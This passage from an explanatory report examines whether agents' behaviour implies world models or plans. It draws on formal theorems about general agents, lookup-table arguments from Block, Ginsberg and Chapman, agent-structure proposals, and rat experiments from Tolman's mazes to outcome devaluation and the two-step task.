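|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this is

√( 0.5 / (50 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.105

The guarantee is looser than the result in the example because it has to hold in every case. Raising the goal depth to 201 halves the limit to about 0.053. Longer goals can also offset an agent's lower success rate. If δ is 0.9, meaning the agent may have only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success, a depth of 451 gives the earlier limit of 0.105.

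The agent may still know little about rare events. If P is 0.01, the error limit at δ = 0.1 and n = 51 is 0.021, about twice P. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating an accident with a 1% chance of happening as impossible.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave the agents goals of different depths and compared the probabilities the method recovered with the true ones.

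For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 with goals of depth 50, but only to 0.031 at a depth of 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at a depth of 600, presumably because these agents contained little accurate information to extract.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement at any failure rate below 1. The method still worked as long as the agents did fairly well on average. This is encouraging for using it on real systems, which are bound to fail at some tasks.

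However, the agents in this experiment already had explicit world models. Each learned the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to calculate which actions to take. The experiment shows that an investigator can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but it does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Agents that need no model

The theorem does not apply to agents with short-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goal with its very next action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities. For example, if every action in a state has the same effect, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information about them. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

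An agent with only one goal can also escape. Take the trolley again, and suppose that a command of size u moves it by bu metres, where b depends on the strength of the motor. A controller that looks one step ahead and minimises the squared distance to the target plus the squared command should choose

u = −bx / (1 + b²)

This gives −0.4x for both a strong motor with b = 2 and a weak one with b = 0.5. The same rule is best for both motors, so nobody could work out the motor's strength from the rule. The thermostat, the bacterium and Brooks's can-collecting robot likewise each have one goal or very few, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in any of them.

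### Chance and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always knows which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, removes both assumptions.

If an agent may choose at random, the method works only when its failure rate is below one half. At one half or above, the agent could toss a coin whenever the investigator offered it two goals. It would still achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, but the investigator would learn nothing from its choices. Even below one half, random choice makes the method less accurate. For the icy move, with 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that never randomises.

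Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by having the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the agent prefers one success to two failures in a row, then P, the probability of success, is greater than (1 − P)², so P is above about 0.38. The investigator can narrow down P by varying the lengths of the two runs, and for long goals the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

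The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that, without a time limit, such an agent can satisfy these goals by moving at random, since it will eventually come back to the right place. It only has to get the first move right, when it decides which goal is more likely to succeed. It might also achieve the goal without being able to tell.

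The goals in this proof concern the true states of the world. If they instead concern only what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about that world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if faster success counted for more.

### Does the agent use the model?

People who take these theorems as evidence for plans need an argument along these lines:

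1. The agent's choices across many goals determine the transition probabilities.
2. So the agent contains a world model.
3. So it uses that model to predict the results of its actions.
4. So it plans.

Richens and colleagues have proved the first statement for the agents they define. Whether the second follows depends on what "contains" means. Suppose a list gives the opening move, left or right, for each value of k in the icy-move example. An investigator could calculate P to within a few hundredths by finding where the entries change, so the list contains the information in P. But a device that only looked up its opening move in the list would never calculate P or predict anything.

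The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth, so a list of choices for every goal would be impossibly long. A real agent that did well on all of them would need a more compact way to produce its choices, and a stored set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. This makes the second statement more plausible for real agents, but this argument relies on a memory limit that is not part of the theorem.

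Richens and colleagues also conclude that a capable neural network must encode a world model in its activations, the activity of its units, because the policy is a function of that activity. This is true only of the network's activity across many possible goals. When the network works on one goal, its activity needs to determine only the next action for that goal. The rest of the information can stay in the connections between units, which determine what the network would do given a different goal.

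The third statement does not follow from the second, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They have shown that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Their method also recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from the agent's own estimates. Zhu distinguishes a policy, which predicts the next action given the history and the task, from a forward model, which predicts what will follow from an action. One system can learn to do both, but a system whose policy would let somebody else reconstruct the forward model may still be unable to produce those predictions itself.

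The fourth statement does not follow from the third either, because a cat that runs to where a mouse will be is predicting without planning.

It is also unclear which real agents meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem might help explain how animals came to have world models, if their ancestors had to succeed at either-or tasks at the first attempt because failure could kill them. But the goals in the proof are unusual. To choose well between "at most 12 successes in 25" and "more than 12", an agent has to judge which is more probable, so the investigator is in effect asking it for the probability. More natural sets of goals may also be enough, as Richens and colleagues expect. Until someone identifies them, it is hard to know whether a rat that finds its way through several mazes is general enough for the theorem to apply.

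The theorem shows that agents that are general enough cannot succeed without some information about how their actions change the world. It does not show whether they consult that information while they act, so some researchers have looked for plans directly inside trained networks.

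## What behaviour reveals about internal structure

However much an agent's choices reveal about its environment, they cannot prove that it plans. A lookup table, which pairs every input or history of inputs with a ready-made action, can copy any planner for any finite length of time:

1. If a planner can receive only a finite number of different inputs at each step, it can meet only a finite number of histories in a given time.
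2. For each history, someone could write down what the planner would do next.
3. A device that finds the history so far in this list, and takes the action beside it, will do whatever the planner would have done in any circumstance that could arise in that time.
4. The device does not predict or compare the results of actions, so it does not plan.

Behaviour therefore never logically entails a plan. Neither does the behaviour an agent would have shown if things had gone differently, because the table covers those cases too. The trolley's small table of formulas worked in much the same way, giving the same moves as a controller that planned at every step.

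### Block's conversation machine

The best-known version of this argument is about intelligence rather than plans. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block attacked the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, taking turns, and storing in a machine those in which the second person's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

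The judge has an hour of sensible conversation with the machine, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block thinks a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems could make puns that nobody had thought of, so he does not conclude that every machine merely borrows its designers' intelligence. The same distinction applies to planning. A route-finding program plans, even though someone wrote it, because nobody had worked out that particular route beforehand. With a table, as with the wind-up toy, all the planning may have happened before the device started.

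One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This reply works well against a definition, but someone who infers a plan from an animal's behaviour is usually looking for the best explanation rather than a logical proof, and an explanation that requires 10<sup>1500</sup> entries in the animal's head is very implausible.

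*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises the objection that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. A conversation longer than an hour would expose the machine, because it would run out of entries. But the programmers could have prepared entries for two hours, so a judge with a fixed amount of time cannot count on reaching the end of them.

### Counting the entries

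On the grid, a table can be quite small. A table of moves for reaching (5,3) needs 19 entries, one for each of the other open cells. Covering every open cell as a goal takes 20 × 19 = 380 entries.

The table grows much faster if the walls can change. If every cell except the start and the goal may be open or blocked, there are 2<sup>23</sup> layouts, or about 8.4 million. A table for the single goal (5,3) needs a move for each open cell in each layout, or about 105 million entries. At two bits per move, the table takes up 26 megabytes, which a phone could hold. But a 10-by-10 grid has 2<sup>98</sup> layouts, about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>, and no table could cover them all. A short program that works backwards from the goal can handle either grid.

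### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers argued about whether robots could use such tables. Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" in 1987 for a stored rule that gives an action for every possible situation, which this report calls a policy. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that universal plans would nearly always be too big to store.

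Suppose a robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and any combination of readings can occur. There are then 2<sup>n</sup> situations. If the robot only has to decide in each one whether to act, the number of possible universal plans is

2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>

Ginsberg compared this with the number of electronic circuits that could store such a plan. A circuit consists of g logic gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 kinds of gate, and each connection can come from any gate or sensor, so the number of circuits is at most

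16<sup>g</sup> × (g + n)<sup>2g+1</sup>

If there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Setting the two numbers equal shows that most plans need at least about 60 gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 sensors and 20 million for 30. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to observe its situation and then reason about it before acting.

Ginsberg illustrated this with Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps moving the blocks that someone is trying to stack. He said that if the baby had moved the first block twice while he fetched the second, he might carry both at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on many details, including whose baby it was, and he doubted that anyone could write down the right response to every combination of them. But he accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations.

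Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary rules. The same calculation would "prove" that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have a structure that a small mechanism can exploit. Ginsberg had suggested that a universal plan could not stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because it would have to prepare for more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program in a day, Blockhead, that copies any stack of blocks placed at the right of the scene. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements.

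Blockhead tracks only five places in the scene, using movable markers. One marker sits on the block it is copying. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter, puts anything on top of that block onto the table, and adds the block to the new stack. Then it moves the first marker up one block and repeats. It never registers which blocks it has put on the table or how the rest are arranged, so most of the 10<sup>56</sup> differences have no effect on it.

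The circuit that chooses these actions has 152 gates, not counting the visual system, which read the program's data about the blocks directly and did much of the processing. Blockhead also copies a stack that serves as a list of what to do next, an aid that a person spelling "fruitcake" from memory lacks. Chapman is still right about his main point, that behaviour far too varied for a table may come from a small mechanism that does not plan.

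Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stored reactions that save time but use more space, and thought some extra space was worthwhile. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), his defence, like Chapman's, relied largely on planning problems having structure. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished rules that cover every situation from stores that cover only some and mainly keep the results of earlier planning. An agent with such a store might plan on Monday and only look up the answer on Tuesday. Someone who observed it only on Tuesday would find no planning under way, even though its behaviour depended on Monday's planning.

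### What changing the goal tests

A wall-follower is much smaller than Blockhead. It starts at (1,3) on the grid, facing up, with its left hand on the outer edge. At each cell it turns left if it can, goes straight if it can't, turns right if the way ahead is also blocked, and turns back only at a dead end. It goes up the left side, along the top and down to (5,3) in eight moves, which is as short as any route a planner could find.

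If the goal moves to (3,3), only two moves from the start, the wall-follower circles the grid forever. The walls of the pocket do not touch the outer edge, so following the outer wall never leads it inside. If someone blocks (3,1) instead of moving the goal, the wall-follower turns aside at (2,1), enters the pocket, comes out and reaches (5,3) along the bottom after 14 moves. An observer might easily think it had made a new plan.

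The table below compares it with four other devices. Both lookup tables send the agent along the top, and the scent spreads from wherever the goal is.

| Device | Goal at (5,3) | Goal moved to (3,3) | Goal at (5,3), with (3,1) blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 19 entries | 8 moves | never arrives | stuck at (2,1) |
| Table with 380 entries | 8 moves | 2 moves | stuck at (2,1) |
| Wall-follower | 8 moves | never arrives | 14 moves |
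| Scent-follower | 8 moves | 2 moves | 8 moves |
| Planner with an up-to-date map | 8 moves | 2 moves | 8 moves |

The wall-follower reaches (5,3) in every one of the 8.4 million layouts that has a route, because the start and the goal both touch the outer edge. Success across a huge range of circumstances is therefore not enough to show that a device plans, or even that it has a map. Moving the goal is a better test because the wall-follower's route does not depend on where the goal is. The new goal has to be off that route, though, and the wall-follower passes through all 15 other edge cells, so it would eventually reach a goal in any of them. An experimenter who counted moves would notice that it takes 15 to reach (1,4), which is next to the start.

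Succeeding with a new goal shows that the device has, or can get, some information about how to reach it. A table with 380 entries already contains that information. To make a stored table an unlikely explanation, an experimenter can test many combinations of goals and walls that nobody could have prepared for. A device that has ready-made answers for half of the combinations and fails on the rest has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests in a row. The scent-follower will still pass them all. To distinguish it from the planner, the experimenter would have to do something that affects only one of them, such as blowing the scent away.

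Behavioural tests can often decide between specific proposed mechanisms, but they cannot rule out every mechanism without a plan. They also don't settle what counts as "goal-directed". *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* reports AI researcher Rohin Shah's suggestion that an agent is goal-directed if one can predict what it does in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. The wall-follower fails this test when the goal is at (3,3). But one commenter on that essay thought a maze solver that always follows the right-hand wall was somewhat goal-directed, even though they found it hard to see a model in it.

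### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. He used "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a system that has a goal and a world model, and uses the model to search its possible outputs for one that should lead to the goal. He admitted that his question was not well specified. The answer would be trivially "yes" if agent-like behaviour were defined as whatever only such an architecture can produce.

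Garrabrant did not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample to his claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, because people may need such architecture to find a table that behaves like an agent. A program that prints every possible table would not be a counterexample either, since someone would still have to pick out the right one. He therefore extended the claim to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, its causal history or the process that brought it to our attention.

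Someone asked Garrabrant about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp may be only part of a larger agent, in which evolution did the searching and her ancestors' environment served as the world model. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution, though he suspected that evolution alone could not produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's.

The extended claim is plausible, but it does not help show that the agent itself plans. The wind-up toy satisfies it because the toymaker planned the route. If evolution counts as a search and the ancestors' surroundings count as a world model, nearly every animal satisfies it too, whatever happens in its brain.

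### Altair's proposal

Alex Altair, who led a small research team on the problem in early 2024, tried to make it precise without relying on causal history. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* treats an agent as having three parts: a world model, a planning module that predicts the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of what it values. The proposal goes like this:

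1. Choose a varied class of environments and a class of policies, described in enough detail to specify their internal structure as well as their behaviour.
2. Run every policy in every environment for t steps and measure how far its overall performance falls short of the ideal.
3. Discard the policies whose shortfall is larger than some threshold, ε.
4. Discard the policies whose descriptions are longer than some limit, ℓ.
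5. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

The length limit deals with lookup tables, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. Altair hoped to find a function f such that, for every remaining policy π,

A(π) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ)

where A(π) measures agent structure on a scale from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. A function that is always 0 would satisfy this but would be useless. Ideally, f would approach 1 as the running time grows, the permitted shortfall shrinks and the length limit tightens, though the limit must always leave room for a real agent.

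In 2024 the claim that good performance implies agent structure was not even a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", still had no exact definition. Altair allowed that some policies might perform perfectly in the long run without agent structure, and said that proving this would be just as exciting as proving the claim.

The grid shows how much depends on the class of environments. If the start and goal stay fixed across the 8.4 million layouts and only arrival counts, a one-megabyte limit excludes the full table but not the wall-follower, which is much shorter than any planner and always reaches the goal. Altair raises this problem with the example of mazes without loops, which a policy can always solve by keeping to the left-hand wall. Allowing the goal to be in any open cell excludes the wall-follower, but if the goal gives off a scent, the scent-follower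 remains.

Even a successful theorem would leave open whether goal-directed behaviour requires stored plans, because a policy could have all three of Altair's parts and still choose one action at a time, without storing several future actions.

### Wentworth's version and Flint's objections

johnswentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, sets out a version that comes closer to the stored-plan model. Suppose a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of possible states. The hope is to prove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process takes in a goal, which can be any of a fairly broad range, and returns a plan for achieving it. Apart from consulting the world model, it exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. This is the planning process F in the formula p = F(g, s(0)). Thomas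 Kwa had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof. johnswentworth would give no credit for showing only that a system behaves as if it had these parts, which rules out results like the good regulator theorem.

In the comments, Alex Flint proposed several possible counterexamples. A virus can make a whole population cough without having a world model or a plan. A computer with a program that exploits a security flaw can take over thousands of other machines. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust. People become immune to the virus, and someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another flaw.

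Flint's example of a computer that breeds robots is harder to answer. Each robot follows simple rules. Every evening the computer picks out the robots that have collected the most of some resource, and the next day it sends out more like them. The system gets better at collecting the resource, but it is hard to identify a world model or a search for plans in it. Flint then imagines a faster version, in which the computer uses video from the robots to learn to predict how well a new design would do, and searches for designs that it predicts will do well. This version has a clear world model and planning process, but they arose as a way of improving a system that already worked, slowly, without them.

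He also described an algorithm that plans without keeping a world model. Suppose an agent on the grid has some evidence about which cells are blocked. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a number of possible maps at random.
2. Score each map by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly towards what would work on each map, giving more weight to the maps with better scores.

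Flint argues that, given enough time, the algorithm should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first worked out each map's probability and then planned. Yet its memory would contain no map that represented its overall beliefs. This is a good objection to the claim that the best agents must keep modelling and planning in separate parts, but it is not evidence against stored plans, because the algorithm stores a plan throughout and keeps improving it. Flint thought separating modelling and planning might be the most efficient design, and said it would be very interesting to prove that.

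### One proposal or several

Sourbut suggests looking for something simpler than a world model and a planner. *Deliberation Everywhere* divides a decision into proposing, promoting and acting. A deliberating system generates several proposals, promotes some over others by some criterion, and acts on the result. A reaction is the special case with only one proposal.

A thermostat reacts, because it adjusts the heating without comparing alternatives. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also reacts, because each step calculates a single change to the network and makes it. Natural selection deliberates, in the sense that mutations supply many variants and the fitter ones spread. A climbing plant does something similar when it sends out tendrils in several directions and the ones that find support and light keep growing. An ant colony also deliberates in this sense,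 even if no single ant does, because workers try different paths and those that find good food leave chemical trails that attract others.

Deliberation is a much broader category than planning. Natural selection and the climbing plant deliberate by testing proposals in the world and keeping what works, whereas a planner predicts what would happen without having to try it. Deliberation also does not always lead to better results. Sourbut notes that gradient descent can do as well as natural selection with far fewer resources, because its single proposal is usually good. A good result is therefore not enough to show that a system compared alternatives.

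The division between deliberating and reacting also depends on how one describes a mechanism. The scent-follower on the grid would be a very simple deliberator if it measured the scent in each neighbouring cell and picked the cell with the strongest. If a sensor instead detected the direction in which the scent increased fastest and turned the wheels that way, the device would only react, although it could make the same moves. Sourbut accepts that such descriptions are partly arbitrary but thinks they are still useful.

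### The intentional stance and the search for a mechanism

Daniel Dennett explains goals without addressing the mechanism behind them. A chess program's next move is usually easier to predict by asking what a good move would be than by tracing the program's operations. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and would act sensibly on them. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as one level of explanation, useful when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or its design. Two different descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

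On this view, the table with 380 entries has goals just as the planner does, as long as the walls stay where they are. The wall-follower seems to have the goal of reaching (5,3) until the goal moves and the prediction fails. We can therefore use the stance to distinguish devices that succeed in different ranges of circumstances, but not mechanisms that succeed in the same range. This is one reason Rajcic and Søgaard reject objective measures of goal-directedness.

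*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* argues that one should ask about mechanism as well as behaviour. It calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if its internal workings can be divided into a goal and a process that pursues it. It draws an analogy with automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several possible paths at once, while a deterministic one is always in a single state. Both kinds can recognise the same sequences, but the deterministic version may need far more states. Checking whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1, for example, takes 11 states in the nondeterministic version and 1,024 in the deterministic one. A machine's behaviour can therefore be simpler to describe as nondeterministic even though the machine is deterministic inside, just as a lookup table can behave like a planner.

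The essay also conjectures that, when goals are complicated and environments diverse, systems that behave as though they had goals will also have mechanisms for pursuing them. It leaves open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could do as well. A commenter pointed out that a maze solver using such rules and one that searches would behave differently in some mazes, even if they behaved identically in every maze tested. This is true of most rules of thumb, such as following a wall, but not of a complete lookup table.

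Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will settle much about its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This shows that goals can be hard to read from connection strengths, but sorting data points is very different from pursuing a goal across varied circumstances. Xu and Rivera, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, had examined the activity of networks instead of their connection strengths. Activity is the more promising place to look for plans, because in most networks the connections stay fixed after training and so cannot hold a plan that the network forms from its present situation.

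## Evidence from animals

Edward Tolman tested rats much as one can test the devices on the grid, by letting them learn a route to food and then blocking it.

### Tolman's blocked paths

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave rats a maze with three paths to food. Path 1 was the shortest and Path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared their last stretch. When a block closed Path 1 before that stretch, the rats learned to take Path 2. Tolman and Honzik then moved the block to the shared stretch, which closed both paths. Most of the rats ran into the block, came back and took Path 3 without trying Path 2.

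A rat that tried the paths in order of preference would have gone to Path 2. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes simulated animals that learn the layout of this maze, plan routes through it and make the same choices as the rats. But a rat could also make these choices with a map and no stored plan. Activity in its brain could spread from the food's location along every path the rat believes is open, fading with distance like the scent on the grid. Once the rat found the shared stretch blocked, the activity could reach the start only along Path 3, so the rat would only need to turn towards the strongest signal.

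Tolman's better-known test is the "sunburst" maze. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained 56 rats to cross a round table, run down an alley and follow three right-angled turns to a food box. The only light came from a lamp behind the box. After each rat had made five full runs, they removed the box, blocked the alley and added new paths radiating from the table. They counted choices among the 12 long paths. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Three rats chose no path within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran down Path 6, while four or five would be expected to do so by chance.

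In 1946, Tolman and colleagues defined "this rat expects food at location L" as meaning that, if its usual path is blocked, the rat will take the path that points directly to L. Some of the rats expected food there by that definition, but it does not specify what happened inside them. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that people distort Tolman's 1948 article on maps when they read it as an early explanation in terms of mental representations. The 1946 definition fits Delmore's view quite well.

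A rat could find Path 6 without a map by keeping a running total of its own movements, which biologists call path integration. From the centre of the table, the training route went 36 inches ahead, 18 to the left, 18 ahead and 60 to the right. That adds up to 54 inches ahead and 42 to the right, or about 38 degrees to the right of straight ahead, which is close to Path 6's angle of 40 degrees.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, doubt that path integration explains the result. Because it is imprecise, it should also have led extra rats down the neighbouring paths, but only five rats took Path 5 or Path 7, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance. Tolman and colleagues argued similarly against the idea that the rats simply ran towards the lamp, since its light reached the neighbouring paths at almost the same angle.

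The larger problem is that other experiments have rarely reproduced Tolman's finding that rats take the shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. The animals or people tested preferred the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments, preferred a path next to the blocked one in 32%, and had no clear preference in 26%. Two groups copied the original apparatus and training closely, but their rats did not take the shortcut. When experimenters moved the lamp, rats did not follow it, though people in virtual versions of the maze often did. No single difference in the rats, the training or the scoring explains why Tolman's result differs from most of the others.

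An animal that misses the shortcut may still have a map. In one virtual version of the maze, groups who seldom took the shortcut could point to the goal as accurately as the group who took it most often. Duvelle and Grieves think other evidence supports cognitive maps, and reject only this maze as a demonstration of them.

A better test, according to *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain*, would require the animal to take the new route at its first opportunity, without earlier reward for the same response, without a cue that marks the goal, and in a setting where simple path integration would not be enough. The sunburst maze had a lamp at the goal, and path integration could have located the goal. Even a rat that passed such a test by running down a straight path would need to remember only one direction, which is much less than a plan.

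### Making the food aversive

Instead of moving the food, an experimenter can change what it is worth to the animal. This is the idea behind outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, introduced in 1981. The procedure has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one food, such as sucrose pellets. They also receive another food that arrives whether they press or not.
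2. Away from the lever, the rats eat one of the foods and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. They come to avoid that food.
3. The rats get the lever back, and the experimenters count how often they press it. Pressing no longer delivers any food.

Rats pressed less if illness had followed the food they used to press for. The last stage has to take place without food, because a rat that pressed and received a nasty pellet could learn directly to stop pressing. Since pressing never led to a bad pellet in this procedure, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

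The best explanation without such knowledge is that reward had strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. But that link formed while the pellets were still good, and nothing in the second stage would weaken it. Illness might instead have made the rats sluggish or averse to the whole cage. The free food controls for this, since rats that had become averse to it pressed more than rats averse to the pellets.

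These rats, unlike the thermostat, are goal-directed in the psychologists' strict sense. However, the experiment involves one action with an almost immediate result. A rat can choose whether to press by recalling what pressing brings and how much it now likes that result. This is arguably the simplest kind of planning, but it does not require a state that lists several future actions.

A rat may have to learn what a food is worth by eating it. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food, then tested them hungry without delivering any food. Hunger did not make them press more unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. The rat's expectation of the food's value therefore seems to be stored from earlier meals rather than worked out from its present needs.

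### When an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams soon found that the effect depends on training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises later work showing that moderately trained rats press less once the food has lost its value, while overtrained rats keep pressing. Psychologists call the overtrained response a habit. Such a habit is a reactive controller, because the lever triggers the pressing regardless of the food's current value.

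Recent experiments partly support this. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training learned to press for one flavour of drink, and later pressed less after drinking that flavour freely than after drinking a different one. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that 44 rats still adjusted their pressing after at least 100 training sessions, although individuals varied. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial. Rats trained this way adjusted their pressing after one session but stopped adjusting it within a few more. A clear signal to act may therefore produce a habit faster than long practice does.

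Inducing habits in people has proved difficult. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. An earlier study had succeeded with extensive training, but several groups could not repeat its result. Researchers can also test for habits by changing the rule so that responding prevents the reward, since a habitual response should continue anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test did not reveal habits either, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

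Two newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to a loss of value, but the most engaged players tended to stay goal-directed even though they practised and won more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants and have not yet checked whether the task predicts everyday habits.

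The failures do not show that people plan everything they do. Participants who know they are in an experiment may pay closer attention to each response than they would when locking the front door at home. Devaluation tests show what controls a response during the test, and the same person could have a habit that the test does not bring out.

### Looking ahead or remembering a value

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan gave a mathematical account of why actions turn into habits. They proposed that the brain has two ways to estimate what an action is worth. A model-based controller stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and works out an action's value by looking ahead. A model-free controller stores only a number, Q, for each action in each situation. In the simplest case, it adjusts this number after every reward r:

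Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the number.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and every press brings one. After long training, both controllers value a press at about 1. Illness then changes the pellet's value to −1. The model-based controller looks ahead to the pellet and immediately values a press at −1. The model-free controller's Q is still 1, since Q contains no information about pellets. The reward r is 0 during the test, so with a learning rate of 0.1, Q falls to 0.9 after one press and to 0.35 after ten. Experimenters look at the first few minutes because both controllers will eventually stop pressing.

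Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the controller with the more certain estimate controls behaviour. Early in training, the model-based controller makes better use of a few experiences. Later, the stored values have settled, while looking ahead still introduces errors. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* emphasises time instead, since looking ahead is more accurate but slower than using stored values. Either account would explain the usual effect of overtraining.

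A model-based controller does not have to store a plan, since it can plan again at every step, as the trolley's controller does.

Researchers often try to tell the controllers apart with the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced for people in 2011 and others later adapted for rats. Simplified a little, the task starts with a choice between A and B. Choosing A usually leads to place X, with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise to place Y, while B usually leads to Y. Each place pays a reward with a probability that drifts over time. If the chance of reward is now 0.8 at X and 0.2 at Y, a planner would value A at

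0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

and B at 0.38, so it would choose A.

Trials with an unlikely transition help distinguish model-free learning from planning. Suppose someone chooses A, ends up at Y and gets a reward there. A simple model-free learner will tend to repeat A because A came before the reward, whereas a planner will tend to switch to B because B is more likely to lead to Y. In Daw's experiment, people's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

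Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan objected in 2015 that some strategies can imitate the planner without looking ahead. After enough practice, an animal can learn a rule that connects where the last reward came from with what to choose next. The table gives the direction in which each strategy leans after a choice of A:

| What happened after choosing A | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Learned rule |
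|---|---|---|---|
| Reached X, reward | A | A | "Reward at X: choose A" |
| Reached X, no reward | B | B | "No reward at X: choose B" |
| Reached Y, reward | A | B | "Reward at Y: choose B" |
| Reached Y, no reward | B | A | "No reward at Y: choose A" |

The rule makes the same choice as the planner in every row, but it is a lookup table with four entries. This is a particular concern with rats, which often need thousands of trials to learn the task and could acquire such a rule in that time. Changing which choice leads to which place would help distinguish the two, because a planner could adjust as soon as it noticed the change, while an animal using the old rule would choose wrongly until it learned a new one.

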